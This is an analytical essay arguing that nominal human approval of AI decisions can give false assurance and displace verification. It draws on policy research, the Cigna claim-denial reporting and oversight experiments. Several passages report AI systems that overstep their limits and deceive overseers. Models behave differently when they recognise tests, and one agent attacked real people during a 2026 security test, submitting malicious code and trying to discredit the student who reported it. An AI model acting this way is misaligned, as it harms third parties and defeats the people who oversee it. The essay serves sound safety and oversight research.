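# Nominal human sign-off on AI decisions as false assurance of safety

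## The argument that human sign-off can displace proof of safety

Human sign-off requires a person to approve an AI system's decision before, or shortly after, it takes effect. For example, a benefits officer confirms an eligibility score, or a programmer clicks "allow" before a coding assistant deletes a file. Governments write this step into law and companies advertise it, usually as a reason to consider the system safe. Critics reply that it often stops few errors. Some also suspect that a recorded approval makes officials and firms less likely to ask for evidence that the system itself works as intended. This would matter most where nobody has confirmed what goals the system is pursuing, which researchers call the alignment problem.

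### Alignment, and how its absence can go unnoticed

An AI system is aligned when it pursues the goals its developers and users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses a slightly wider definition that also includes human values and norms. On either definition, alignment is separate from ability, so a very capable system can still be misaligned.

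The problem arises because developers train a modern model rather than write its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what the training will produce. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the target developers set is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. In goal misgeneralisation, the model draws the wrong lesson from its training examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Until then, it would have behaved just like an agent that had learned to go after coins.

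A good record in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of alignment. Tests can mislead too. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, so a model may behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Asking a model what it thinks is right doesn't help much either. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios, starts from the observation that a model can correctly say that lying is wrong and still lie when telling the truth has bad consequences.

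In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried during a security test to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often went ahead with the attack under conditions in which, when questioned separately, it said the attack would harm real people. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently did the same, although the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. The researchers add that a model's bad reasoning can defeat the software that monitors it by supplying an excuse for the conduct. A human approver who relies on the model's account of its actions would seem to face the same problem.

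### Evidence about the system, or a person who stops its errors

Human approval appeals to people partly because of this uncertainty. If no test can settle how a system will behave, it seems prudent to have someone check before it does anything irreversible. When OpenAI launched an "agent mode" in 2025 that lets ChatGPT act on websites and in other software, it acknowledged new risks and assured users that "you're always in control", since the system would ask permission before consequential actions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats that assurance as typical of how the industry thinks about human approval. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) observes that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy. Legislators can easily understand this safeguard, and they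 can adopt it before anyone has solved alignment.

Verification is a different kind of protection. It means gathering evidence that the system itself is aligned or safe, through tests, audits or study of its internals. Methods for verifying alignment are still immature. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, describes one attempt in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). The institute tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and separately whether they could tell a test from real use. Two Anthropic models could, when prompted, distinguish the sabotage tests from real use, which makes their good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence of safety. The institute also tried only a limited set of scenarios.

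Sign-off works one decision at a time and covers only the decisions that a person reviews. The approver can stop a bad output without knowing how the system arrived at it. Verification, where it succeeds, also covers decisions that the system has not yet made. Bengio and colleagues list the two separately among technical safeguards and describe defects in each. Verification tools rest on assumptions and rarely perform competitively in practice. Human approvers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output without enough scrutiny, and there is a limit to how fast they can decide.

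Since the defects differ, a careful developer would want both human sign-off and evidence of safety, and each can help the other. For example, an approver who finds and records errors adds to the evidence about the system. Critics are concerned about organisations that treat the approver's presence as if it were that evidence.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) disputes some people's expectation that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. It argues that no amount of training will remove failures, because they result directly from building systems flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs. Developers commonly adjust models according to which outputs people prefer, and the paper predicts that if the people giving the ratings are no longer judging well, the model will learn from their poor judgement. Weak approval would then contribute to misalignment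 as well as miss it. The paper proposes checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality.

### Green's survey of government policies

The concern that human approval might replace scrutiny developed in research on government. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites a 2020 article on European policy in which Koulu warned that a human in the loop might become an "empty procedural shell". Ben Green (2021), who works on algorithms in public policy, then surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in public bodies, and compared what they require of people with the evidence on what people can do. An early draft from September 2021, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), counted 40 policies, and the journal version appeared in 2022.

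The 41 policies fall into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, so adding a person changes how the rule applies. Fourteen stress that the human decision-maker keeps discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice. Seven require the human input to be "meaningful".

Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Officials are supposed to recognise when the algorithm is wrong and correct it, but the research Green reviews suggests that they generally cannot do this reliably.

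The second flaw is that, because the oversight does not work, a policy requiring it legitimises faulty or controversial tools without fixing their problems. Governments adopt algorithms with a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency that chose the tool and the vendor that built it can blame the person who made the final decision. One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing although the vendor kept its method secret. The court relied on the fact that judges retained their discretion. Green would instead require agencies to justify both the algorithm and the human role before adopting the algorithm.

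The objection that human review makes a tool look legitimate depends on the other flaw, that officials fail to catch most errors. If they did catch most errors, their role would be a good reason to permit an imperfect tool. Green's case therefore depends heavily on the behavioural evidence. Green drew on policy texts, earlier research and examples, but did not measure whether agencies with human reviewers went on to test their algorithms less than agencies without them.

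### The argument in four premises

The general argument needs more than Green's two flaws, and it is easier to assess when its steps are separate:

1. Sign-off as organisations practise it catches few of the failures that matter.
2. Regulators, firms and the public believe that it catches many.
3. Because of that belief, they demand or supply less verification.
4. The verification lost is worth more than the protection gained.

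If all four hold, adding sign-off makes people less safe. The first two alone establish only false assurance, which is more confidence in a safeguard than its protection warrants. A safeguard that people overrate can still do some good. None of this requires bad faith, although a firm may deliberately exploit people's confidence in sign-off, which is one form of what critics call safety-washing.

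Premise 1 is a claim about the catch rate, the share of an AI system's wrong or harmful decisions that the human reviewer stops. Measuring it requires knowing independently which decisions were wrong and observing reviewers under their normal workload. The words "that matter" are also important, because a reviewer who corrects nine small mistakes but misses one catastrophic action has a high catch rate and still gives poor protection.

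Good evidence for premise 2 would compare people's estimates of the catch rate with the real figure. A law that requires human review is only suggestive, because legislators may want a human decision-maker for other reasons, such as giving citizens someone to appeal to. Much of the literature reports the belief as common knowledge. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), for instance, states that many deployments treat the formal presence of a reviewer as evidence of meaningful control, and calls the result "fictional human oversight" where the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. That seems plausible, but it describes practice and does not measure what anyone believes.

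Premise 3 is the hardest to establish because it is causal. Finding firms that have a human approver and little testing would not prove it, since carelessness might well explain both. Better evidence would be a rule that waives testing when a human is present, or a comparison of similar organisations before and after one of them introduced sign-off. Sign-off could also have the opposite effect, because reviewers who keep finding errors generate complaints, which can lead to audits.

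Premise 4 calls for a comparison of harms, and how demanding it is depends on how many failures reviewers catch. Suppose all failures are equally bad and reviewers stop a share *c* of them. Sign-off leaves people worse off only if the loss of verification multiplies failures by more than 1/(1 − *c*). With a catch rate of 20%, failures would have to rise by more than a quarter. With a catch rate of 80%, they would have to rise to more than five times their original number. The first and fourth premises are linked, because the worse sign-off performs, the less verification has to be lost before the arrangement does net harm. Losing an audit that could not have detected the fault, however, does not make anyone less safe.

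### From government algorithms to alignment

Green wrote about government algorithms such as risk scores, and extending his case to alignment needs a separate argument. Green took part of that step early, in a Slate article that addressed companies as well as policymakers. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Kak and Green, 2021) objects to presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as "an antidote to algorithmic harms", in a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes. Still, a company can rely too much on a human reviewer without having neglected alignment.

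Some differences make premise 1 more credible for advanced AI than for risk scores. A crude risk score does not adapt to the person checking it, but a model trained on human approval can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Passi and Singh, who studied AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users grow complacent. Other differences help the reviewer. A programmer who doubts a piece of code can run it, whereas a judge who detains a defendant on the strength of a risk score never learns whether that person would have reoffended.

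Premise 3 probably transfers least well. A public agency often buys its algorithm from a vendor and may have little ability to test it. The leading AI developers already test their models at length for commercial, legal and safety reasons. The claim that they would test more without a human in the loop would need specific evidence.

Reliance on people has entered at least one argument about alignment itself. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue unintended goals covertly. The argument assumed that the company would oversee its AI systems at least as well as it oversees its employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the objection that this baseline is "asserted, not demonstrated". Such oversight is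 broader than sign-off, and the objection does not show that DeepMind tested any less because of the assumption. But a document meant to supply evidence of safety still relied on that assumption.

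## When human involvement is only nominal, and how much it protects

Human involvement is nominal when a person approves every decision an AI system makes but has almost no effect on which decisions go through. This usually happens because the reviewer lacks something that real review requires. Most reviewers fall somewhere between completely useless and very good, so the argument's first premise depends on how many failures they stop.

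### What a nominal reviewer lacks

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and says a reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. Lacking just one of these can be enough to make the review nominal. A doctor with an hour for each case will struggle to correct a diagnosis if she sees only the software's own summary of the patient. A clerk with the full file may see that the software misread it, but that changes nothing if only a manager can reverse the score and the manager never does. Missing incentives are easier to overlook. If an employer counts the cases a reviewer clears but never finds out which were wrong, objecting takes the reviewer time and brings no reward.

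In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, a person must have access to signs that something is wrong, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the person needs permission, skill and the willingness to act, and there must be an action that would reduce the risk without unacceptable drawbacks. When the researchers applied this framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between the two. A second signature may therefore add less protection than it appears to.

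An organisation could meet all these conditions without stopping a single harmful decision. Gaube and colleagues therefore judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

The software's design also limits the reviewer. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this using an oracle machine, which in the theory of computation is a program that pauses at certain points, asks an outside source a question and continues with the answer. Here the outside source is the human reviewer. The paper counts a question as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and it does not count simply halting the program as a result.

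Chiodo and colleagues use this definition to separate three arrangements:

- In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real questions, so the person can only let it finish or stop it. A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or refuse works this way.
- In endpoint action, the program asks exactly one real question, at the end, and the answer becomes the output. The driver picks from several routes.
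- In involved interaction, the program asks more than one real question, perhaps with no fixed limit. The driver has a say throughout, from when to travel to how many stops to make.

Much sign-off is trivial monitoring by this definition, since the approver can only allow or refuse. The label is a little harsh, because a veto is often all a reviewer needs to prevent harm, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to stop a system is a crucial safety role. They favour involved interaction because a reviewer learns something about what the system is doing from each real question, but they concede that long exchanges can tire people and hide superficial engagement. Their classification therefore describes how much a reviewer could change, and reviewers may change much less in practice.

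In 2019, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser drew a related distinction between apparent and actual human involvement. A signature on a decision is apparent involvement. Laws that require "meaningful" review are meant to ensure actual involvement, which is much harder to observe from outside.

### Why the override rate cannot settle the matter

The override rate, the share of all decisions that the reviewer changes, is the easiest figure for an organisation to produce. A very low rate does not reliably indicate rubber-stamping, and a higher one does not reliably indicate diligence.

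Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and reversing a correct decision makes it wrong. One reviewer finds and reverses exactly the 100 wrong decisions, which leaves no errors. Another reverses 100 decisions chosen at random. On average, this corrects one error and introduces 99 new ones, leaving 198.

| Reviewer | Decisions overridden | Override rate | Errors caught | Catch rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
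|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 100 | 1% | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| Random | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 198 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The random reviewer has the same override rate as the perfect one but leaves almost twice as many wrong decisions as someone who approves everything. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, and the reviewer overrides a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones, the override rate is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The catch rate is *c*, which can't be calculated from the override rate alone. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* similarly argues that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the model is good or the review is ceremonial, and the approvals look the same in both cases.

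The override rate is more useful alongside an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. If an audit finds errors in 1% of decisions and reviewers override only 0.1%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors, and they may catch none. One way to directly measure the share they catch is to plant known errors among the decisions.

### The Cigna claim denials

How long reviewers take can reveal more than how often they override the AI, because nobody can examine a medical claim in a second. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal company documents, including a spreadsheet of the number of cases each medical director had handled, which former Cigna doctors said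 were all denials. One director handled 121,000 in the first two months of the year.

The system, PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. If a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for denial and passed it to a doctor to sign. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed in batches without seeing patient records. One doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

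These reviewers were physicians with the competence and formal authority to decide, but they lacked time and independent information. They also had little reason to object, since Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

Cigna rejects this account. It told the reporters that their work was "biased and incomplete" and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Cigna also said that patients "are not denied care" because the review takes place after treatment, according to AIS Health's *News Briefs*. When patients sued, Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case and called the reporting "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to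 toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. The timing of the review affects how much harm a wrong denial can do, but it has no bearing on whether a doctor looked at the claim.

If the reporting is accurate, this was nominal review. The reported figures do not include the share of denials that were wrong, so they cannot be used to work out how many of those the doctors caught. Many mistakes would never have come to light, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed the denial of coverage for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The case shows how an organisation can reduce a review step to a formality, but it is weak evidence about advanced AI because the software was a fairly simple matching system.

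### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch AI errors, a figure missing from the Cigna case. For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 37.5% were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system with 96% accuracy. The researchers had edited the advice so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the final block they also paired the sound of one recording with the picture of another, as an extra clue that something had broken.

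Participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants in effect caught 58% of the errors there. That is only 8 percentage points better than ignoring the advice and guessing at random, since there were only two possible answers.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, a technique meant to keep them thinking for themselves. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly as the advice got worse, and from the second block onwards it was higher than the accuracy people achieved with the advice. Some participants evidently had the right answer and abandoned it when the AI disagreed. In the last block, 52% of final answers were correct in the group that answered first, compared with 65% in the group that saw the advice first. The researchers had predicted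 the reverse.

The problem was different in the first block, where participants would have scored 90% by accepting all the advice but reversed more good advice than bad. Schlicker and colleagues connect this with a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard for a safeguard. A reviewer might make people safer by stopping the few dangerous errors, yet lower overall accuracy by wrongly reversing a larger number of harmless decisions.

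Few participants realised that the system was failing, which may be the finding most relevant to alignment. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported noticing that it had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked explicitly about changes. People can correct many individual answers without concluding that the system is broken, and they then have no reason to alert anyone who could investigate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such failures because they can track results across many patients.

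This was a small laboratory study of one isolated task. The participants had no patient in front of them and little other clinical information, which probably made errors harder to spot than in a clinic. But they had no other patients waiting and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

Radiologists caught fewer errors in another experiment, described in the review article *Augmentation or erosion*. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated roughly 80% of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists rated only 46% correctly, compared with 25% for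 the moderately experienced and 20% for the inexperienced.

### Why attention costs more as errors become rarer

In both experiments, the AI made far more errors than a successful commercial product would. Its suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms and half of all the heart sounds. Reviewers might not do better with a more accurate system, because they would have less reason to pay attention.

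Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, have analysed nominal human review as a problem of pay. According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), they found that when a firm pays for accuracy and cannot observe effort, the payment needed to keep a reviewer working rises as the AI's error rate falls, in inverse proportion to it.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that checking a decision costs the reviewer effort worth $1, that a check always finds any error, and that the firm pays the reviewer a bonus for every correct decision. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1% it must be at least $100, and at 0.1% at least $1,000. The firm also pays this bonus on almost every decision, because almost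 all of them are correct whether or not anyone checks them.

Few firms would pay what it takes to get careful review. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists other options a rational manager might choose, including delaying better AI, accepting occasional failures, or using a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. A firm that keeps the review step without paying for the effort is likely to end up with nominal review.

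The model allows for other outcomes. Some reviewers check carefully out of professional pride or fear of harming someone. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative says that professional norms alone will not sustain attention, but the calculation cannot prove this claim about people. The result also depends on tying pay to observed accuracy. A firm that adds known errors to the queue raises the error rate the reviewer faces, which increases the return on checking.

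*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, so a confident mistake would receive the least scrutiny. It also found that people generally gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Reviewers can therefore resist the AI's correct decisions as well as miss its confident errors, which complicates the usual picture of reviewers who defer to the machine.

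### Reviewers who did catch failures

The most encouraging evidence comes from a workplace study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined call workers who used a risk score to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. A technical fault had made the software display some incorrect scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

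The study examined real decisions by people doing their ordinary jobs, so on this point it deserves more weight than a laboratory session with simulated advice. It also fits the account of what reviewers need, because the workers could compare the score with the report itself and could override the recommendation, even if doing so took extra effort. They could tell wrong scores from right ones to some degree, which refutes the idea that human review is always nominal but does not establish that they caught most of the errors.

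A person also stopped one of the attacks in the July 2026 security test involving Mythos 5, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled (*Incident Report*, 2026). It found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, a finding quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

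In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source software project, and the human maintainer, who decides which contributions the project accepts, refused it. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports this from the institute's technical report. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had noticed that the code was malicious and warned the maintainer.

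Human review did catch a failure here, and a more serious one than a misread heart sound. But the maintainer was in a much stronger position than a typical approver. A maintainer can inspect the code without relying on the contributor's description, and the project does not change until the maintainer agrees. There was also no employer that had bought the agent and presented it as reliable. The student's part depended on luck as well as skill, because an open project, unlike most workplaces, lets strangers look at proposed changes.

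Willison (2026) quotes AISI's statement that all the attempts failed and that, to its knowledge, no harm resulted. Human reviewers should not be credited with all 19 failures, since an attack can fail for many reasons. The institute's own staff were slower to react. Their security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began on 25 July. The staff were not approving the agents' actions one by one, so this delay is evidence about monitoring, not sign-off.

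### How far premise 1 holds

There is good evidence that sign-off catches few of the failures that matter when reviewers are rushed and see only what the system shows them, but that claim is too strong for human review in general. In the two medical experiments, catch rates ranged from 20% to 58% when the advice was consistently or partly wrong, and the call workers and the maintainer show that people with their own information and real authority can do useful work. A more defensible claim is that outsiders who know only that a reviewer is present have almost no idea how many failures that reviewer stops. Because attention takes effort, there is also some reason to expect catch rates to fall as systems improve, unless organisations take steps to prevent it.

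These figures are harder to apply to a misaligned system, because most of them concern errors that arose independently of the reviewer. If a model has learned from human approval how to persuade its reviewers, they may catch a smaller share of its errors than tests with ordinary errors suggest. The closest medical evidence is a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, described in Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* When researchers steered AI advice towards harmful choices, only 2 of 225 physicians detected the manipulation.

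Harm may also build up over many steps. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* warns that a system can pass a check at every turn of a long interaction while the interaction as a whole becomes unsafe. An approver who sees one step at a time could judge each step correctly and still let the harm through. Counting wrong decisions would not reveal the problem, because every decision could be correct.

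Misalignment can be obvious, however. The agent that went to the coin's old position would have looked foolish to anyone watching, and an approver with a veto could easily have stopped it. Human sign-off should work tolerably well against misaligned behaviour that a competent person would recognise on sight, but it is much less likely to work against a system that adapts to its reviewers. The AISI test had some features of both cases. A student could recognise that the code was malicious, but SC Media reports that the agent tried to discredit him when he raised the alarm.

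## Whom human sign-off reassures, and when that is safety-washing

A reviewer who misses most errors does less damage if everybody knows it. A patient who knows that her doctor stops only one bad treatment plan in five can ask for a second opinion, but she probably won't if she thinks the doctor stops four in five. The argument's second premise is that regulators, firms and the public all have this kind of false assurance.

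Suppose an AI system produces 100 bad plans a year. If people believe human reviewers catch 80% of them, they expect 20 to reach patients. If reviewers really catch only 20%, 80 reach patients, four times as many as expected. In general, if people believe the catch rate is *b* and it is really *c*, (1 − *c*)/(1 − *b*) times as many failures get through as they expect. A small overestimate can therefore matter a great deal when people trust a safeguard almost completely. If they believe the catch rate is 99% and it is really 90%, they are wrong by only nine percentage points, but ten times as many failures get through as they expect. People can also underestimate a good reviewer, and then fewer failures get through than they expect.

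### Two hospitals with the same software

Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux illustrate the problem with two imaginary hospitals in *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article for general readers. Both hospitals are short of staff and use an AI tool called DocBot to plan treatment. AutoMedica fully automates its plans, while doctors at BetterTogether review the plans and can change them. Langer, Baum and Laux ask readers which hospital they would trust more.

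Most people would presumably choose BetterTogether. They would be right only if its doctors correct more errors than they introduce, which patients cannot see. In the article's example, DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and the doctors 80%. If the doctors always substituted their own diagnosis, the hospital's accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%, so they can help only by overriding DocBot selectively. Of every 100 DocBot diagnoses, 90 are right and ten are wrong. If the doctors wrongly change 1% of the right ones, they must correct 9% of the wrong ones to break even. If they wrongly change 10%, they must correct 90%.

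Langer, Baum and Laux claim that the doctor's mere presence can raise patients' trust and help the hospital adopt the tool, even if the diagnoses get no better. They reason that people expect a human to consider their individual circumstances, show empathy, explain a decision, listen to an appeal and answer for mistakes. They add that even a purely symbolic human role may make an automated process feel familiar, much as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone.

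Only some of these expectations concern errors. A doctor who catches no mistakes might still comfort a frightened family. But the other expectations can be false too, since the doctor may not understand DocBot well enough to explain its plan, or may lack the authority to change it. Trust in BetterTogether could therefore be misplaced in several ways, and it could also be partly deserved. The argument about verification concerns the belief that the doctor catches DocBot's errors.

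### Does a reviewer make the public trust AI more?

According to In-Mind, a growing number of studies show that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. But one of the two works it cites for this, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), did not find that effect. In its two experiments, everyone read the same answers to four medical questions, on subjects such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. The researchers told one group that a doctor had written the answers, another that an AI had, and a third that a doctor and an AI had produced them together.

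In the first experiment, 1,050 participants rated the doctor's advice as more reliable than the AI's by 0.28 standard deviations, a small effect, and more reliable than the joint advice by 0.29. Their reliability ratings for the joint advice and the AI's did not differ. Ratings of empathy followed the same pattern. The second experiment, with 1,230 participants representative of the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, showed the same pattern for both ratings. Its participants were also less willing to follow advice if they believed that AI had played any part in it.

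The second experiment comes close to testing sign-off. Participants in the joint group were told that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented a chatbot's advice, and only those who remembered this stayed in the sample. At the end, everyone could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. In the joint group, 22.9% did so, compared with 18.5% in the AI group, but chance could easily produce that difference between groups of 410. Telling people about human review did not clearly increase their trust in the AI, even though a doctor had in fact checked the answers for accuracy, all of which came from ChatGPT.

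People may even trust a doctor less for using AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a doctor's competence at 3.85 points on average without any mention of AI, and at between 3.58 and 3.71 when the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. They were also less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who used AI. The experiment had no condition in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the doctor made the AI more acceptable, but it suggests that trust in a doctor doesn't automatically extend to the AI they use.

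Other experiments did find that a human role reassures people. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 223 people a scenario in which a city uses AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the city sends the owner a warning letter based on the AI's output. In the other, a civil servant evaluates the output and decides whether to send the letter. Participants rated the process with the civil servant as much more capable, and the civil servant's involvement accounted for about a third of the variation in those ratings (η² = 0.32). They also rated it as more benevolent, but the average stayed negative, rising from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3.

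The conflict may arise because people care who makes the decision. Yurrita and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which a human merely supervised the AI, checking either every decision or only those where the AI had low confidence. Neither study found a significant difference in how fair people thought the process was. Reis and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment by Aoki in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when assured that humans would unequivocally remain the decision-makers. These studies differ in their tasks and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

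If it is right, how an organisation describes its approval step matters a lot. A brochure can describe the same step as "the AI decides and a doctor checks" or as "the AI advises and a doctor decides". When the doctor approves everything, both descriptions are formally accurate, but the second would probably reassure more people.

A preference for human review can also have little to do with catching errors. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people expect a human reviewer to be easier to influence than an algorithm, and so to give them a better chance of a favourable outcome. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Somebody appealing against a refused loan may reasonably want a reviewer she can persuade, without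 necessarily thinking that the reviewer will notice when the AI is wrong.

According to *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people found advice more credible when it was attributed to a nurse, but this effect was modest compared with the effect of the content. They tended to believe recommendations that matched their expectations, whether these were attributed to a nurse or an AI. Patients might therefore believe an AI's plausible mistake whether or not a human had signed off on it.

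None of these experiments varied how good the human was at catching errors, which a test of premise 2 requires. A better experiment would tell one group that the reviewer stops 90% of errors, tell another that the reviewer stops 10%, and give a third no figure. If the third group trusted the system about as much as the first, that would suggest people assume the reviewer is very good. The experiments also did not compare people's estimates of a catch rate with the real figure. Ratings of trust, fairness or comfort cannot replace that comparison, because someone can trust a reviewer a little more and still underestimate how many errors she catches.

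Opinion surveys are similarly limited as evidence that human sign-off reassures people. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss residents the same questions in early 2022 and in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The options were decisions by humans alone, by humans with AI assistance, by AI with possible human intervention, and by AI alone. Support for human-only decisions rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. The public evidently wants humans involved, but people who want humans to decide without AI may not be reassured when a human approves an AI's decision.

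### Managers, buyers and regulators

The beliefs of patients and citizens matter less to the overall argument than those of the people who decide how much testing to pay for or require, but there is much less evidence about what these decision-makers believe.

An experiment in Switzerland offers some indirect evidence. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, most of them students, to predict how well American high-school students had done in a maths test. Participants could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers told them that both were equally accurate on average. In one group, the estimate automatically became the participant's prediction, while in the other, participants could adjust it first.

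When people had to accept a model's estimate unchanged, they chose the model in 66% of cases. Being able to adjust the estimate raised that share by seven percentage points and raised people's average confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100. Yet their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large. Like many reviewers at work, they got no feedback on their accuracy during the task.

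This is the closest any of these studies comes to observing false assurance, because the researchers measured confidence and accuracy in the same setting and found that only confidence improved. But the effect is small, and a confidence of 48 out of 100 is only moderate. The participants also reviewed the estimates themselves, whereas a hospital director buys software for other people to check. She may be more sceptical of her staff than they are of themselves, or she may know less about how the checking goes. Sele and Chugunova found that the vast majority of participants thought a human should almost always monitor an algorithm's decisions, even after an exercise in which monitoring had not improved accuracy. Nobody had told them how accurate they were, so they had little reason to change their minds.

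Most of the evidence on regulators comes from what they write. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI, including systems used in hiring and health care. Langer, Baum and Laux, in In-Mind, call this approach "at best, empirically naïve", because there is little evidence that oversight reduces risk in the way legislators expected. They also note that the Act contains an explicit warning that people may rely too heavily on AI, and that it requires risk evaluation, documentation and monitoring. Given these provisions, legislators can't have believed that a human reviewer catches everything.

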